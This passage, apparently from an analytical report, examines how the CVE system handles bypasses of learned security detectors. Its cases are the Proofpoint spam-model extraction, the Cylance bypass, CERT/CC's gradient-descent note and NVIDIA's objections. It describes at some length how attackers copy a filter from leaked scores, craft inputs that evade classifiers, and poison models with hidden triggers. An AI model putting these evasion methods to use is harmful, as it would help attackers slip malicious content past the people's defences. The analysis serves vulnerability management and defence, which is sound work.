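In most of these decisions, a CVE number goes to an error that somebody can locate in code or configuration. Engineers could find the parser that trusted a false header, the reused file identifier and the function missing from the blocklist. BullWall's threshold also fits this pattern, although calling it an error is debatable. The Cylance bypass fits because it had no such error and got no number.

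Being able to locate an error does not guarantee a CVE number, though. ClamAV failed to read the 2026 archives at an identifiable point in its code, but CERT/CC withdrew the number because victims' own software could not open the archives either. Vendors also differ over ordinary software bugs. InfoGuard Labs found that a low-privileged user could permanently stop most Windows EDR agents by exploiting how they handled certain existing system objects, but only some of the affected vendors assigned a CVE number.

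The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because rejected reports often leave no public record. The CVE catalogue would look much the same if vendors had quietly closed hundreds of parser errors as detection gaps. It also doesn't show how many researchers never requested a CVE identifier because a vendor's policy already excluded missed malware.

CVE-2019-20634 is the hardest case to fit into the pattern because Proofpoint's email filter was a machine-learning detector and the researchers attacked what it had learned.

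## What a CVE record says about a learned filter: the Proofpoint case

Companies use Proofpoint Email Protection to filter messages before they reach the mail server. In 2019 the filter added details of its spam score to a message's header, a block of technical information that most mail programs hide. Customers mainly used these details to see how the filter had scored a message. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an attacker could also obtain them by emailing addresses that did not exist. If the filter passed on such an email, the customer's mail server could bounce it back to the sender with the score still in the header.

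Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference in September 2019. According to their description, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), their code steals "scored datasets" and builds a "copy-cat model". They trained the copy on emails with known scores, a technique called model extraction. By studying the copy, they could learn which wording received favourable scores, and an attacker could then write emails to suit. AVID (2023) reports that the researchers got malicious emails past the live system this way, but gives no success rate.

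MITRE published CVE-2019-20634 on 30 March 2020, nearly seven months later. The CVE rules at the time did not exclude detection bypasses. The header that exposed the model's scores is an easily identified flaw, even though a fault in what the model had learned would be hard to locate, so the case is less of an exception than it first appears. MITRE's description covers both collecting the scores and writing emails that score well, so it is unclear which of the two led to the CVE being assigned.

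### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint argued that a copy of the score was of limited use, though it did not deny that someone could make one. The score came from MLX, an engine that detects spam and plays no part in blocking viruses or other malware. It was an interim value inside MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said nobody could reverse-engineer that engine from a batch of collected scores.

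The distinction between spam and malware matters less than it might seem, because a malicious email can ask for a password or a payment without containing malware, and a spam filter is one of the defences against such messages. The interim score would still be useful to an attacker if it tended to rise and fall with the final one, and Proofpoint did not say how closely the two were related. The newer engine is a better answer, because scores collected at one address would reveal less about how the filter treats another. But Proofpoint said only that the "vast majority" of customers used it, and gave no number.

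Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on a feature that checks whether a recipient exists, which prevents the bounced messages. Customers could also stop the filter from adding the header. Either change would prevent more scores from leaking, but the model would still score messages the same way, and the researchers would still have the datasets they had already collected.

The CVE record has no "disputed" tag, but it links to Proofpoint's reply. A program that reads only the record's fields will miss what a person can learn by following the link.

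### The weakness type

MITRE entered "n/a" as the weakness type in its record, and NIST supplied one in the NVD. NIST's first label was apparently CWE-20, improper input validation, which still appears in CXSecurity's *Vulnerability CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the early entry. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) now lists CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison". The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) suggests that NIST chose this label in April 2022.

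MITRE's *CWE-697* applies the term "incorrect comparison" to a product that compares two things for a security purpose and gets the comparison wrong. One of its examples is a program that treats two trucks as the same if their make and model match, though it should also check the year. Another is a login routine that checks only as many characters of the password as the user typed, so it accepts "p" for "password". A programmer could correct either with a small change to the code. The label loosely fits a spam model, which in a sense compares a new message with messages it has seen before, but it doesn't indicate that the product contains a trained model or that someone copied the model.

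MITRE discourages using CWE-697 for real vulnerabilities because it is one of the broadest types in the catalogue, and suggests choosing a narrower type beneath it where possible. One of these, *CWE-1039*, has existed since March 2018. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar technique to recognise complex inputs, but do not properly handle inputs that someone has altered or constructed to mislead them. Using it would have shown readers that the flaw involved adversarial examples. The current entry lists "automated cyber defense" as a target, and one of its suggested remedies is to make a model's output less detailed so that attackers learn less from it, which is much the same as removing the score header.

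NIST may have chosen the broader type, CWE-697, because it is on the shorter list that MITRE keeps for labelling published vulnerabilities, while CWE-1039 does not appear to be. Even CWE-1039 would have described only the misleading emails. A type for exposed information, such as CWE-200, would have fit the leaked scores better.

CWE-1427, added to the catalogue in 2024, covers products that build a language model's prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from its developer's instructions. It would have been misleading on the Proofpoint record, because the emails contained no instructions for a language model. It seems better suited to the malware-analysis tools described earlier, which give a language model text from a suspicious file. But the guidance reproduced in *CWE-1427*, a page run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, suggests that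 another type may fit better when the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, and a malware file is such material. The cover stories that Choi and colleagues tested gave the model no instructions, so CWE-1039 would probably describe them better.

CNAs do not apply either type consistently. In July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1039* listed six CVE records. One concerns Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric sign-in, and another concerns a chatbot that could reveal users' credentials. A third concerns Cisco products that failed to inspect certain file transfers, and its description mentions no trained model. CIRCL lists 32 records under CWE-1427, including a flaw in IBM's operating system for business servers that has no apparent connection with language models. The Proofpoint record is not listed under CWE-1039, so someone searching there for attacks on learned detectors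 would miss it.

### A version range that ends on a date

The CVE description covers Email Protection "through 2019-09-08", which would normally suggest that a later release fixed the flaw. But Proofpoint replied that all versions are affected, and named no fixed version. The date probably comes from the researchers. Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding* (2019), an index page for their code, lists the repository as created at 01:51 UTC on 9 September, when it was still 8 September in the United States.

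MITRE's record has machine-readable fields for the vendor, product and version, but all three contain "n/a". NIST added the product's name and a version range ending on 8 September 2019, but Proofpoint doesn't number its releases by date. Its advisory on another flaw in its email filtering lists versions such as 8.14.2 (Proofpoint, 2020). A vulnerability scanner might flag every release, including future ones, because 8 is less than 2019. That would match Proofpoint's statement, but only by accident. A scanner built to compare dates might flag nothing.

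An ordinary version number would not have solved the problem, because it doesn't identify which spam rules a customer had at a given moment. Proofpoint says it updates those rules every five minutes. At that rate, it made about 59,000 updates in the 204 days between the end of the range and the publication of the CVE record.

Proofpoint presented the updates as an obstacle to the attack, and they probably would make a copied model less accurate over time. But Proofpoint did not say in its reply whether the updates retrain MLX or only change rules that work alongside it. If the model stayed the same, much of what the researchers learned from their copy would still have been true.

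A customer's exposure also depended on settings, which a range of affected versions cannot show. The attack required the filter to accept mail for nonexistent addresses and write the header, and it was less useful where the newer engine was running.

Dates can define the affected range for a service that the vendor hosts. CIRCL lists a November 2026 record for Kiro Web, a hosted development tool from Amazon, with an affected range of 18 May to 30 October 2026. Amazon controls the service, so it can fix the flaw for everyone and tell customers that they don't need to do anything. The record is slightly inconsistent, because its description puts the flaw "before" 30 October but its range includes that day. The flaw also depended on which language model the tool was running. Amazon named five examples in the description, because the version range covers only Kiro Web itself.

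### Scoring a fooled filter

The NVD also lowered its severity score for the flaw. The score was 6.4 out of 10 in CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of March 30, 2020* (2020). CXSecurity's copy shows that this score used version 2 of CVSS and counted a partial loss of both confidentiality and integrity. The NVD now counts no loss of integrity and rates the attack as more complex, which brings the score under the same version to 4.3, according to GCVE (2020). The NVD also gives a score of 3.7 under version 3.1, based on the same judgements as the "revised" score in Proofpoint's reply. The early entry did not link to that reply, so NIST's analysts probably changed their assessment after reading it.

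In CVSS v3.1, the base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it does. Each judgement has a fixed numerical weight. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable product, the formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* adds the two parts and rounds up to the next tenth. The Proofpoint flaw was judged to be exploitable over the network (0.85) through a highly complex attack (0.44) that needed no login (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85). The only harm was a low loss of confidentiality (0.22).

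Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 1.41

The total is 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7. The loss of confidentiality presumably refers to the leaked scores. The filter's wrong verdict on an attacker's email adds nothing to the severity score, although the attack was meant to cause it. The severity score therefore reflects only the leak, even though the record's weakness type describes, at most, the wrong verdict.

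A scorer could instead rate the defeated filter as a high loss of integrity, which has a weight of 0.56. That raises the impact to 3.60 and the score to 5.9. Rating the attack complexity as low as well changes its weight from 0.44 to 0.77 and raises the score to 7.5.

| What the scorer counts | Attack complexity | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Exploitability + impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
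| Leaked scores only (Proofpoint) | High | Low | None | 2.22 + 1.41 | 3.7 |
| Leaked scores and a weakened filter | High | Low | Low | 2.22 + 2.51 | 4.8 |
| A defeated filter | High | None | High | 2.22 + 3.60 | 5.9 |
| A defeated filter, with an easy attack | Low | None | High | 3.89 + 3.60 | 7.5 |

The CVSS specification from FIRST gives some support to the higher scores, because its definition of a high loss of integrity includes "a complete loss of protection". Microsoft rated the Windows Hello flaw as a high loss of integrity with no loss of confidentiality. The flaw scored 5.1 because the attacker had to be at the computer, and the same ratings for an attack over the network would give 5.9. But fooling a spam filter only delivers an email, whereas an attacker who fools a sign-in system can get into someone's account. The filter presumably also kept catching spam that wasn't written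 to evade it.

Rating the loss of both confidentiality and integrity as low, which gives a score of 4.8, seems closest to the facts. It isn't a perfect fit either, because FIRST defines a low loss of integrity in terms of an attacker modifying data, and here the attacker changes only their own email.

Proofpoint's high rating for attack complexity is easier to defend. FIRST allows it when an attacker must put measurable effort into preparation, and collecting scores to train a copy of the filter seems to qualify. The settings the attack needs are not a good reason for the rating, because FIRST tells scorers to assume the product is in the vulnerable configuration. The researchers' published code reduces the work for later attackers, though they might need to collect new scores if the model has changed.

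Proofpoint did count later harm when it scored the other flaw, CVE-2019-19680. Malformed emails could get malicious attachments past the product's file checks. Proofpoint scored this flaw 8.9, with high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, even though a user still had to open the attachment and other defences still worked. The 8.9 includes a reduction for the available patch, and the base score is 9.6. Changing only the attack complexity to high, as in the spam case, lowers the base score to 8.3.

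Proofpoint had reason to treat the two flaws differently, because an attachment scanner, unlike MLX, is meant to stop malware. But the gap between their scores, 3.7 and 8.3, comes mostly from how much of the attack the scorer counts after the filter fails.

None of these scores depends on the bypass rate. A scorer could choose the same value for every field whether carefully written emails got past the filter 20% or 95% of the time. Attack complexity is the field closest to measuring the rate, because FIRST describes a low-complexity attack as one with "repeatable success", but the field has only two settings. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can send many emails. If each email had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be 89%.

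Some records also include a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In May 2026 the estimate for the Proofpoint flaw was 2.1%, higher than for about 84% of CVE records. The estimate doesn't measure how often an attempt succeeds, so it can't substitute for a bypass rate.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023, and the NVD has officially supported it since July 2024, according to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*. Version 4.0 scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. A scorer could therefore record a spam filter's wrong verdict as a loss of integrity in the filter, and any later damage to the recipient's computer as harm to another system. Readers can now see which harm the scorer counted, which removes an ambiguity that also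 affected the Russian score for the Cylance bypass.

The new version, 4.0, doesn't add a bypass rate. In the base measures listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, attack complexity is still either low or high. A new measure, attack requirements, records whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target, but not how often it works. Optional supplemental measures, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack, do not change the score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

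NIST has not scored the Proofpoint flaw under CVSS version 4.0, and there is no simple conversion from the old score. Two records in CIRCL's list have scores under both version 3.1 and version 4.0. The score for a flaw that let users extract a chatbot's hidden instructions rises from 4.3 to 5.3 in the newer version, while the score for the Kiro Web flaw falls from 8.8 to 7.5.

### Records after April 2026

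NIST supplied the Proofpoint entry's weakness type, product name and version range. If MITRE published the same record today, NIST might add none of them to the NVD. Under its April 2026 policy, NIST labels records outside the three priority groups "not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Anyone can email NIST to request these details, and it will schedule the work as resources allow.

Many security products would probably still qualify because federal agencies use them. A product without federal customers would qualify only if it counted as critical software or if attackers were known to exploit the flaw. But exploitation of a learned detector may be hard to recognise, because an email written to fool a filter looks much like one the filter happened to miss.

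The Proofpoint entry keeps the details NIST gave it. NIST used to re-examine every modified record, but now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects those details. A poor choice such as CWE-697 may therefore stay unless someone asks NIST to reconsider it.

The policy is unlikely to be temporary. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and NIST has moved its backlog of records from before 1 March into the unscheduled group.

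For flaws like Proofpoint's, losing NIST's weakness type and version range would matter little, because the weakness type was too general and the version range was hard for a scanner to use. Losing a routine second score matters more. The NVD's original score of 6.4 included the effect on the filter's verdicts, which Proofpoint's 3.7 left out. However, the NVD's independent score did not last even under the old policy.

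Some CNAs now provide much more detail than MITRE did in 2020. Amazon published its record for Kiro Web with a product name, a version range, two weakness types and two severity scores. CISA then added an assessment of whether an attacker could automate the attack and whether a successful attack would give total or partial control. Both are among the criteria in CISA's 2026 directive. The Proofpoint record has no such assessment, so a federal agency using the filter would have to make its own.

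## Whether flaws in a model itself should get CVE identifiers

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent rather than a specific product. Gradient descent is the usual method of training a neural network. It repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who had written the Cylance note, and two colleagues warned that an attacker who can influence what such a network classifies can make it give wrong answers. They considered this a vulnerability in the algorithm itself. On that view, every product built with the algorithm shares the flaw, so it is unclear whether a CVE number should go to the product, the model inside it or the training method.

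### The claim about gradient descent

The note's formal statement concerns a trained network. Training searches for the weights that minimize the average error, but the best weights are usually too hard to compute, so the search stops at a set that is good enough. According to CERT/CC, someone can then take an input x and find another input x′ that differs from x by less than an amount ε but gets a different label.

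CERT/CC described ε as "arbitrary", but it can't be arbitrarily small for every input. A neural network's score changes gradually as its input changes, so a file that scores well above the threshold needs some minimum change to fall below it. The statement is more plausible if ε is a small distance fixed in advance. Even then, CERT/CC generalised from published attacks and did not prove the statement.

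The formal statement fits malware badly. It covers only neural networks, although attackers can also fool detectors built from decision trees, such as the EMBER model. It also covers only small changes, but as Spring and colleagues pointed out later in 2020, anyone who can alter a file can usually alter as much of it as they like. Researchers limit the size of the change mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. On the other hand, the statement counts any misleading list of features as a success, even if no working program has those features.

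CERT/CC's plainer version, that an attacker can get the result they want with "sufficient effort", fits malware better but is hard to disprove. If a commercial antivirus product resists an attack, defenders of the claim can always say the attacker gave up too soon. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Its examples were speech recognition, face recognition and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road. None involved malware, though CERT/CC warned that defences around the model matter most for security tools, because their function exposes them to input from attackers.

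CERT/CC notified no vendors about VU#425163 and listed none, since it considered the information generic. It would also have had trouble finding the right vendors, because they seldom disclose which algorithms they use. It knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended surrounding the model with other defences and using adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. VU#425163 has no CVE number and, like the Cylance note, shows a severity score of 0 with none of the values filled in.

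### Requests for a register

Product developers and security teams often don't know about flaws familiar to academics, and a public register could help. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted manipulation, whereas CERT/CC wrote the opposite in March 2020.

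Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft asked researchers to register the vulnerabilities they found "in a trackable system like CVE" so that manufacturers would hear about them. They observed that analysts who read about a new attack mostly want to know whether their own organisation is affected, but that organisations had no way to scan for such flaws. They left open how to score the flaws and how to tell whether a repaired model still had the same weakness.

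This request was for tracking, which a register other than CVE could also have provided. More recently, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* called for "new AI vulnerability standards" within frameworks such as the CVE Program.

### Numbering the algorithm

Spring and three colleagues considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. Three of the four had also written VU#425163, which the group used as an example of a flaw in an algorithm. For trained models, they used the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from two widely used object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, and called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

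At least one algorithm already has a CVE identifier. CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, a method of turning any file into a short fingerprint, because two different files can be made to have the same fingerprint. The identifier applies to MD5 itself, and every program that relies on MD5 inherits the flaw. But MD5 has a published internet standard, so the standards body can act as the vendor, and developers could switch to a stronger method. Nobody owns gradient descent, and Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with it.

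They nevertheless concluded that the 2020 CVE rules supported assigning VU#425163 a CVE identifier. One of their arguments was that an acceptable rate of missed malware could itself count as a security policy, which an attacker would violate by supplying many files of a normally rare kind. This argument suits learned detectors particularly well, and vendors do set thresholds with such rates in mind. It would be harder to make today because the current rules advise against assigning CVE identifiers to bypasses of imperfect detection.

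### The six steps of vulnerability management

Spring and colleagues followed both ideas through discovery, intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

If flaws in models received CVE identifiers, vulnerability discovery would change little, except that academics who study attacks on models would count as vulnerability researchers. They had published more than 1,900 papers since 2014. Deciding what counts as one flaw would be harder. All models trained with a flawed algorithm would share one CVE number, because nobody could fix them independently. Numbering each model separately would avoid this, but some models exist only briefly during development, while others, such as YOLOv2, stay available for years. Spring and colleagues also believed that an attacker who knows a model's defences can fool any trained model, so every released model would have at least one open CVE number.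 They thought this might usefully warn people against relying on models carelessly.

At intake, analysts have to score the flaw. CVSS scores reflect a reasonable worst case, but an algorithm's worst case depends on which product uses it. For theirs, Spring and colleagues chose a car that misreads the road and crashes. They assumed an easy attack over the network that needs no login or user action and affects more than the vulnerable component, and they rated the losses of integrity and availability as high. The formula gives 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10.0. If the car doesn't crash and only integrity is lost, the score falls to 8.6. The highest score in the previous section's table was 7.5, for an easily defeated spam filter. Scoring gradient descent itself would give the car and the spam filter the same score.

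Spring and colleagues expected most trained models to score above 9.0 on CVSS because developers can build a published model into many products. They suspected that these high scores reflected a flaw in CVSS. Scoring is less of a problem for a commercial malware detector, because the scorer at least knows what the model is for.

They estimated that numbering models would add no more than several hundred records a year. Even 500 would be only about 1% of the 48,171 records reported for 2025 in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). But they also expected every released model to have an open number, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The total would depend on how many versions and copies of a model could share a number, and they acknowledged that tracking these would be difficult.

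During analysis, a security team needs to know which of its products contain the flaw. Spring and colleagues expected some vendors to resist naming their algorithms, claiming they are trade secrets. They thought assigning identifiers to models was more promising for finding countermeasures. To counter the T-shirt, a building's guards could require uniforms or use infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. A warning that gradient descent can be fooled suggests only general precautions.

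Coordination works poorly when the flaw is in an algorithm, because the algorithm has been public for years and no list shows which products are affected. A flaw in a published model can be reported to the publisher, but the publisher may not be ready to receive the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Security vendors are more used to vulnerability reports, so this is probably less of a problem for learned detectors.

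Assigning CVE numbers to models could also discourage openness. Spring and colleagues worried that researchers would see a CVE number as a mark against their work and share fewer models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a workshop, raises the related concern that, without settled norms for disclosure, a company may prefer not to look for vulnerabilities in its AI systems.

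The academic custom of publishing without notice would cause conflict at the disclosure step under either version. The lack of a reliable fix makes this worse. Workshop participants discussed whether coordinated disclosure is feasible for flaws that nobody can patch. If no patch is coming, there is no obvious date to publish.

The last step, response, is to find and protect the affected systems. Spring and colleagues doubted that a simple scan could detect a vulnerable algorithm, and finding a vulnerable model inside a product would also be difficult. They warned that CVE identifiers might have no practical effect because nobody would connect them to systems in use. A learned detector sold as a product is easier to find because scanners can already identify security software. However, its version number may not show which model it is running.

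Spring et al. made no final recommendation, but their colleagues preferred to treat VU#425163 as a type of weakness. That seems right for gradient descent, because a type such as CWE-1039 can convey the same warning without giving security teams a task they can never close. Assigning a CVE identifier to a flaw in a particular model is easier to defend, because the model has a publisher and identifiable users.

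### NVIDIA's objections

NVIDIA, which publishes AI models as well as software for running them, opposes assigning CVE identifiers to most flaws in models. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) divides proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some are ordinary bugs in the software around a model. Others involve supply-chain tampering, such as altered weights. The rest are statistical behaviours that NVIDIA considers inherent to models, including susceptibility to adversarial examples.

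In NVIDIA's view, CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and it proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE identifier. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users identify and fix it. NVIDIA believes models almost never meet either test, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attack it in some known way, and a separate record for each model would only repeat what security teams already know.

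It compares models to databases. In a SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form, and a careless application passes it to the database, which executes it. The database works as designed, so the flaw belongs to the application that failed to check the input. By the same reasoning, an application should control who can query its model, limit what the model reveals, and watch for hostile inputs.

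NVIDIA's reasoning would support a CVE number for Proofpoint's Email Protection, because the product around the model leaked the scores. It is less clear what the reasoning implies about emails that the model scored too favourably.

### When the product is the classifier

A learned detector has roughly the role that NVIDIA assigns to the application in its database example, because other software relies on it to recognise hostile input. A vendor can add further checks around the model, but the model and checks still form a product meant to recognise malicious content. If flaws belong to the application, a bypass that defeats the whole product is a flaw in that product. A CVE record could name CylancePROTECT and its affected versions without treating the model's weights file as a separate product.

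A buffer overflow counts as a flaw even though the program executes its instructions exactly as written, because the result defeats what the program was supposed to do. The same reasoning applies if NVIDIA objects that the model still performed inference as designed, because a malware detector is supposed to recognise malware whose author is trying to hide it. The comparison has limits, because a vendor expects occasional misses, while a programmer doesn't plan for any overflows.

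NVIDIA's second question is more useful here because it separates two claims about Cylance's model. One is that the model treated text from a particular game as far too strong a sign that a file was safe. That error was specific to Cylance, which could reduce it, and customers needed to know which version had the correction. The other is that an attacker who searches long enough will probably find other harmless content that lowers suspicion. This may be true of most learned detectors, and assigning each one a CVE identifier would give customers nothing new to act on. NVIDIA's test therefore supports an identifier for the reported bypass but not for the general susceptibility to such attacks.

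A flaw in a model shouldn't be denied a CVE identifier only because it has no complete fix. The CVE rules allow identifiers for flaws without a fix, and customers can respond by adding another layer of protection. But an identifier that stays open for years would cause trouble for organisations with strict patching policies. The case for an identifier is therefore strongest when the vendor can show that an update removes at least the reported error.

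At least one vendor seems to have assigned a CVE identifier to an error in a trained model. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a device by recognising its owner's face. Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but released no details about its response, according to Spring and colleagues. Face ID is a security product, so it is closer to a malware detector than to the object detectors in the T-shirt example. But fooling Face ID, like fooling Windows Hello, gives an attacker access directly.

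### The exception for poisoned models

NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that an attacker has poisoned during training. For example, the attacker might teach an image classifier to give a wrong label whenever a hidden trigger appears. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE number, because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can track and the bad behaviour is reproducible. It still thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better way to handle these cases.

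A flaw in a learned malware detector could qualify for a CVE identifier. If someone got mislabelled files into a vendor's training data, as in the poisoning experiment described earlier, the vendor might be able to identify the affected versions, remove the files and retrain the detector. Customers could then use the CVE record to find out which version to install.

NVIDIA's reasons for the exception depend only partly on the attacker's intentions. The Cylance weights that favoured text from a game were also part of a particular product version, and the bypass they caused was reproducible. A customer would have been just as exposed whether an attacker or Cylance's engineers had caused the error. Malicious training is better evidence that something went wrong, since the vendor can't describe the result as a trade-off it chose. But if a flaw deserves a CVE identifier because it is specific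 and trackable, some accidental errors should qualify too.

### The CVE Program's draft playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since at least 2024. Its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August describe an AI working group that did not yet have a charter. The Program had published one blog post on AI vulnerabilities, and the group was working towards a second. The group was discussing whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability, and how to identify versions of a service that might change more than once a day. Both questions also apply to learned detectors, because their errors are a form of poor output and their models may change without a new product version.

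By December the group had 30 members and was preparing a survey on which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. One board member worried that outside organisations would define the scope if the CVE Program gave no guidance. The survey produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The group was still working out how to distinguish terms such as "model" and "system", which may explain part of the disagreement. People who agree on a case may seem to disagree if some are answering about the product and others about its model.

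The guidance, which became known as a playbook, took longer than planned. In April 2025, the CVE Program (2025) expected the group to review a first draft on 12 May. A working draft was circulating by the end of May, but a later update to the CVE Board gave 7 July as the expected date of the first draft.

The CVE Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. The playbook was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it focused on prompt injection and on bugs in loading saved models, which can let a malicious file run code. The working group told the board that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. That is close to NVIDIA's position, and it would leave open what to do when an application's main function is to recognise malicious input. Board members asked for clearer distinctions between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits,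 and supported adding case studies to the CVE website. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

The Program appears not to have published the playbook as of early December 2026. In January 2026, members of the CVE Board still said that deciding what counts as a vulnerability was complex and ambiguous when existing guidance didn't clearly cover a case. A CNA deciding whether a bypass of a learned detector counts as a vulnerability therefore still has only the general rules.

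The CVE Program's most visible AI work in 2026 has been about software flaws that AI finds, not flaws in AI models. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on 30 July, according to the CVE Program (2026). Participants described a sharp rise in reports, many of them duplicate or false, and the work needed to check them. The Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign numbers to flaws they discover in other suppliers' products, for an initial six months. The companies would have to provide reproducible evidence and have people validate the findings. They would also have to give any supplier that is not a CNA 72 hours to get a number elsewhere.

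These efforts could affect learned detectors indirectly. AI companies may find more parser errors in security products, and the CVE system already covers such errors. But the pilot adds no criteria for deciding whether a misclassification is a vulnerability, and the large number of reports leaves CNAs less time for difficult cases.

### How many CVE records concern AI

Some flaws involving AI already have CVE numbers. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using AI agents, some of which proposed classifications while others criticised them. The system classified about 1.57% of the records as AI-related.

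| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| Unrelated to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe conventional flaws in the software used to build or run AI, as NVIDIA and the working group would expect. The roughly 670 adversarial records are not a count of flaws in models, because the group could include CVE identifiers assigned to applications, such as one that lets an attacker's text redirect a language model. The figures also don't show how many of the records involve security products.

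The adversarial category is also so small that occasional mistakes by the agents could change it considerably. If they wrongly put 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records into it, they would add about 630, nearly as many as it contains. They could also miss records that belong there, because short CVE descriptions often leave out the model's role. Maugeri recommends using full advisories and other outside sources in future work, which would help with records like Proofpoint's.

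Maugeri found that disclosures with implications for adversarial AI had increased since 2024. The increase could reflect more attacks, more products containing language models, or more willingness to assign CVE identifiers. It doesn't show that CNAs have agreed to treat a model's mistakes as vulnerabilities, and the mixed results of the working group's survey suggest that they haven't.

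## How a learned detector is repaired and the repair checked

Engineers fix a bypass of a learned detector by changing what produces the model's weights, such as the features, the training examples or the constraints on training, and then usually retraining the model. The model has no faulty line of code to correct, and because training set the weights together, changing one by hand could spoil verdicts on files unrelated to the bypass. Retraining can change the verdict on any file, so a repair that stops one bypass may also cause false alarms or let through malware that the old model caught.

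### Cylance's three measures

Cylance's patch of July 2019 combined three changes, which BlackBerry described in a sentence each. One added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. BlackBerry didn't explain how the controls detect manipulation. If they can identify text appended to a finished program, the parser can leave it out. In the earlier linear example, the additions worth −2.5 and −2 would then never reach the model, and the malicious file would keep its score of 4. That would stop Skylight's version of the bypass, but an attacker might get around the controls by putting the text where ordinary programs keep theirs.

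Cylance also changed the model to detect when some features become "proportionally overweight", which presumably means that they dominate the score. The game's text had done that. Limiting the influence of any one group of features would weaken the attack, including the version that repeated the text. The limit would be less effective against an attacker who collected harmless content from many programs, so that no group stood out.

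The remaining change removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. If these included the strings from the game, adding those strings anywhere in a file would have no effect. The model would also lose whatever information the strings had provided about legitimate software.

CERT/CC still thought that an attacker could almost certainly manipulate the score through the remaining features. Cylance's model remained a neural network that weighed signs of harmlessness against signs of harm, so an attacker only had to find other signs of harmlessness. Besides the comparison with face recognition, CERT/CC cited some evidence that classifiers of network traffic are fairly easy to deceive, even though an attacker's traffic must follow a set structure.

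Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that a quick fix based on a blocklist "would be defeated easily". He thought a real repair would require Cylance to choose its features differently, rely much less on strings, retrain the model and validate it rigorously. Cylance did more than add a blocklist, but it changed its cloud scoring within three days, which left little time for the validation Ashkenazy described.

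### Retraining on modified samples

The most common general remedy is adversarial training, which here means adding correctly labelled modified malware to the training data. In the linear example, the training data would then include many malicious files that contain the harmless additions, so training would move the weights of −2.5 and −2 towards zero.

Retraining a detector on adversarial examples can work very well against a known attack. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a type of model that a well-known commercial antivirus product uses to classify reports of a program's behaviour in a sandbox. They trained a program to attack the model by altering the reports, using only changes that an attacker could produce by modifying real malware, and retrained the model on the results. After several rounds, the attack's success rate fell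 from about 100% to about 0%. This result covers only the kinds of change they had listed in advance, and they warn that adversarial training can make a model weaker against other attacks.

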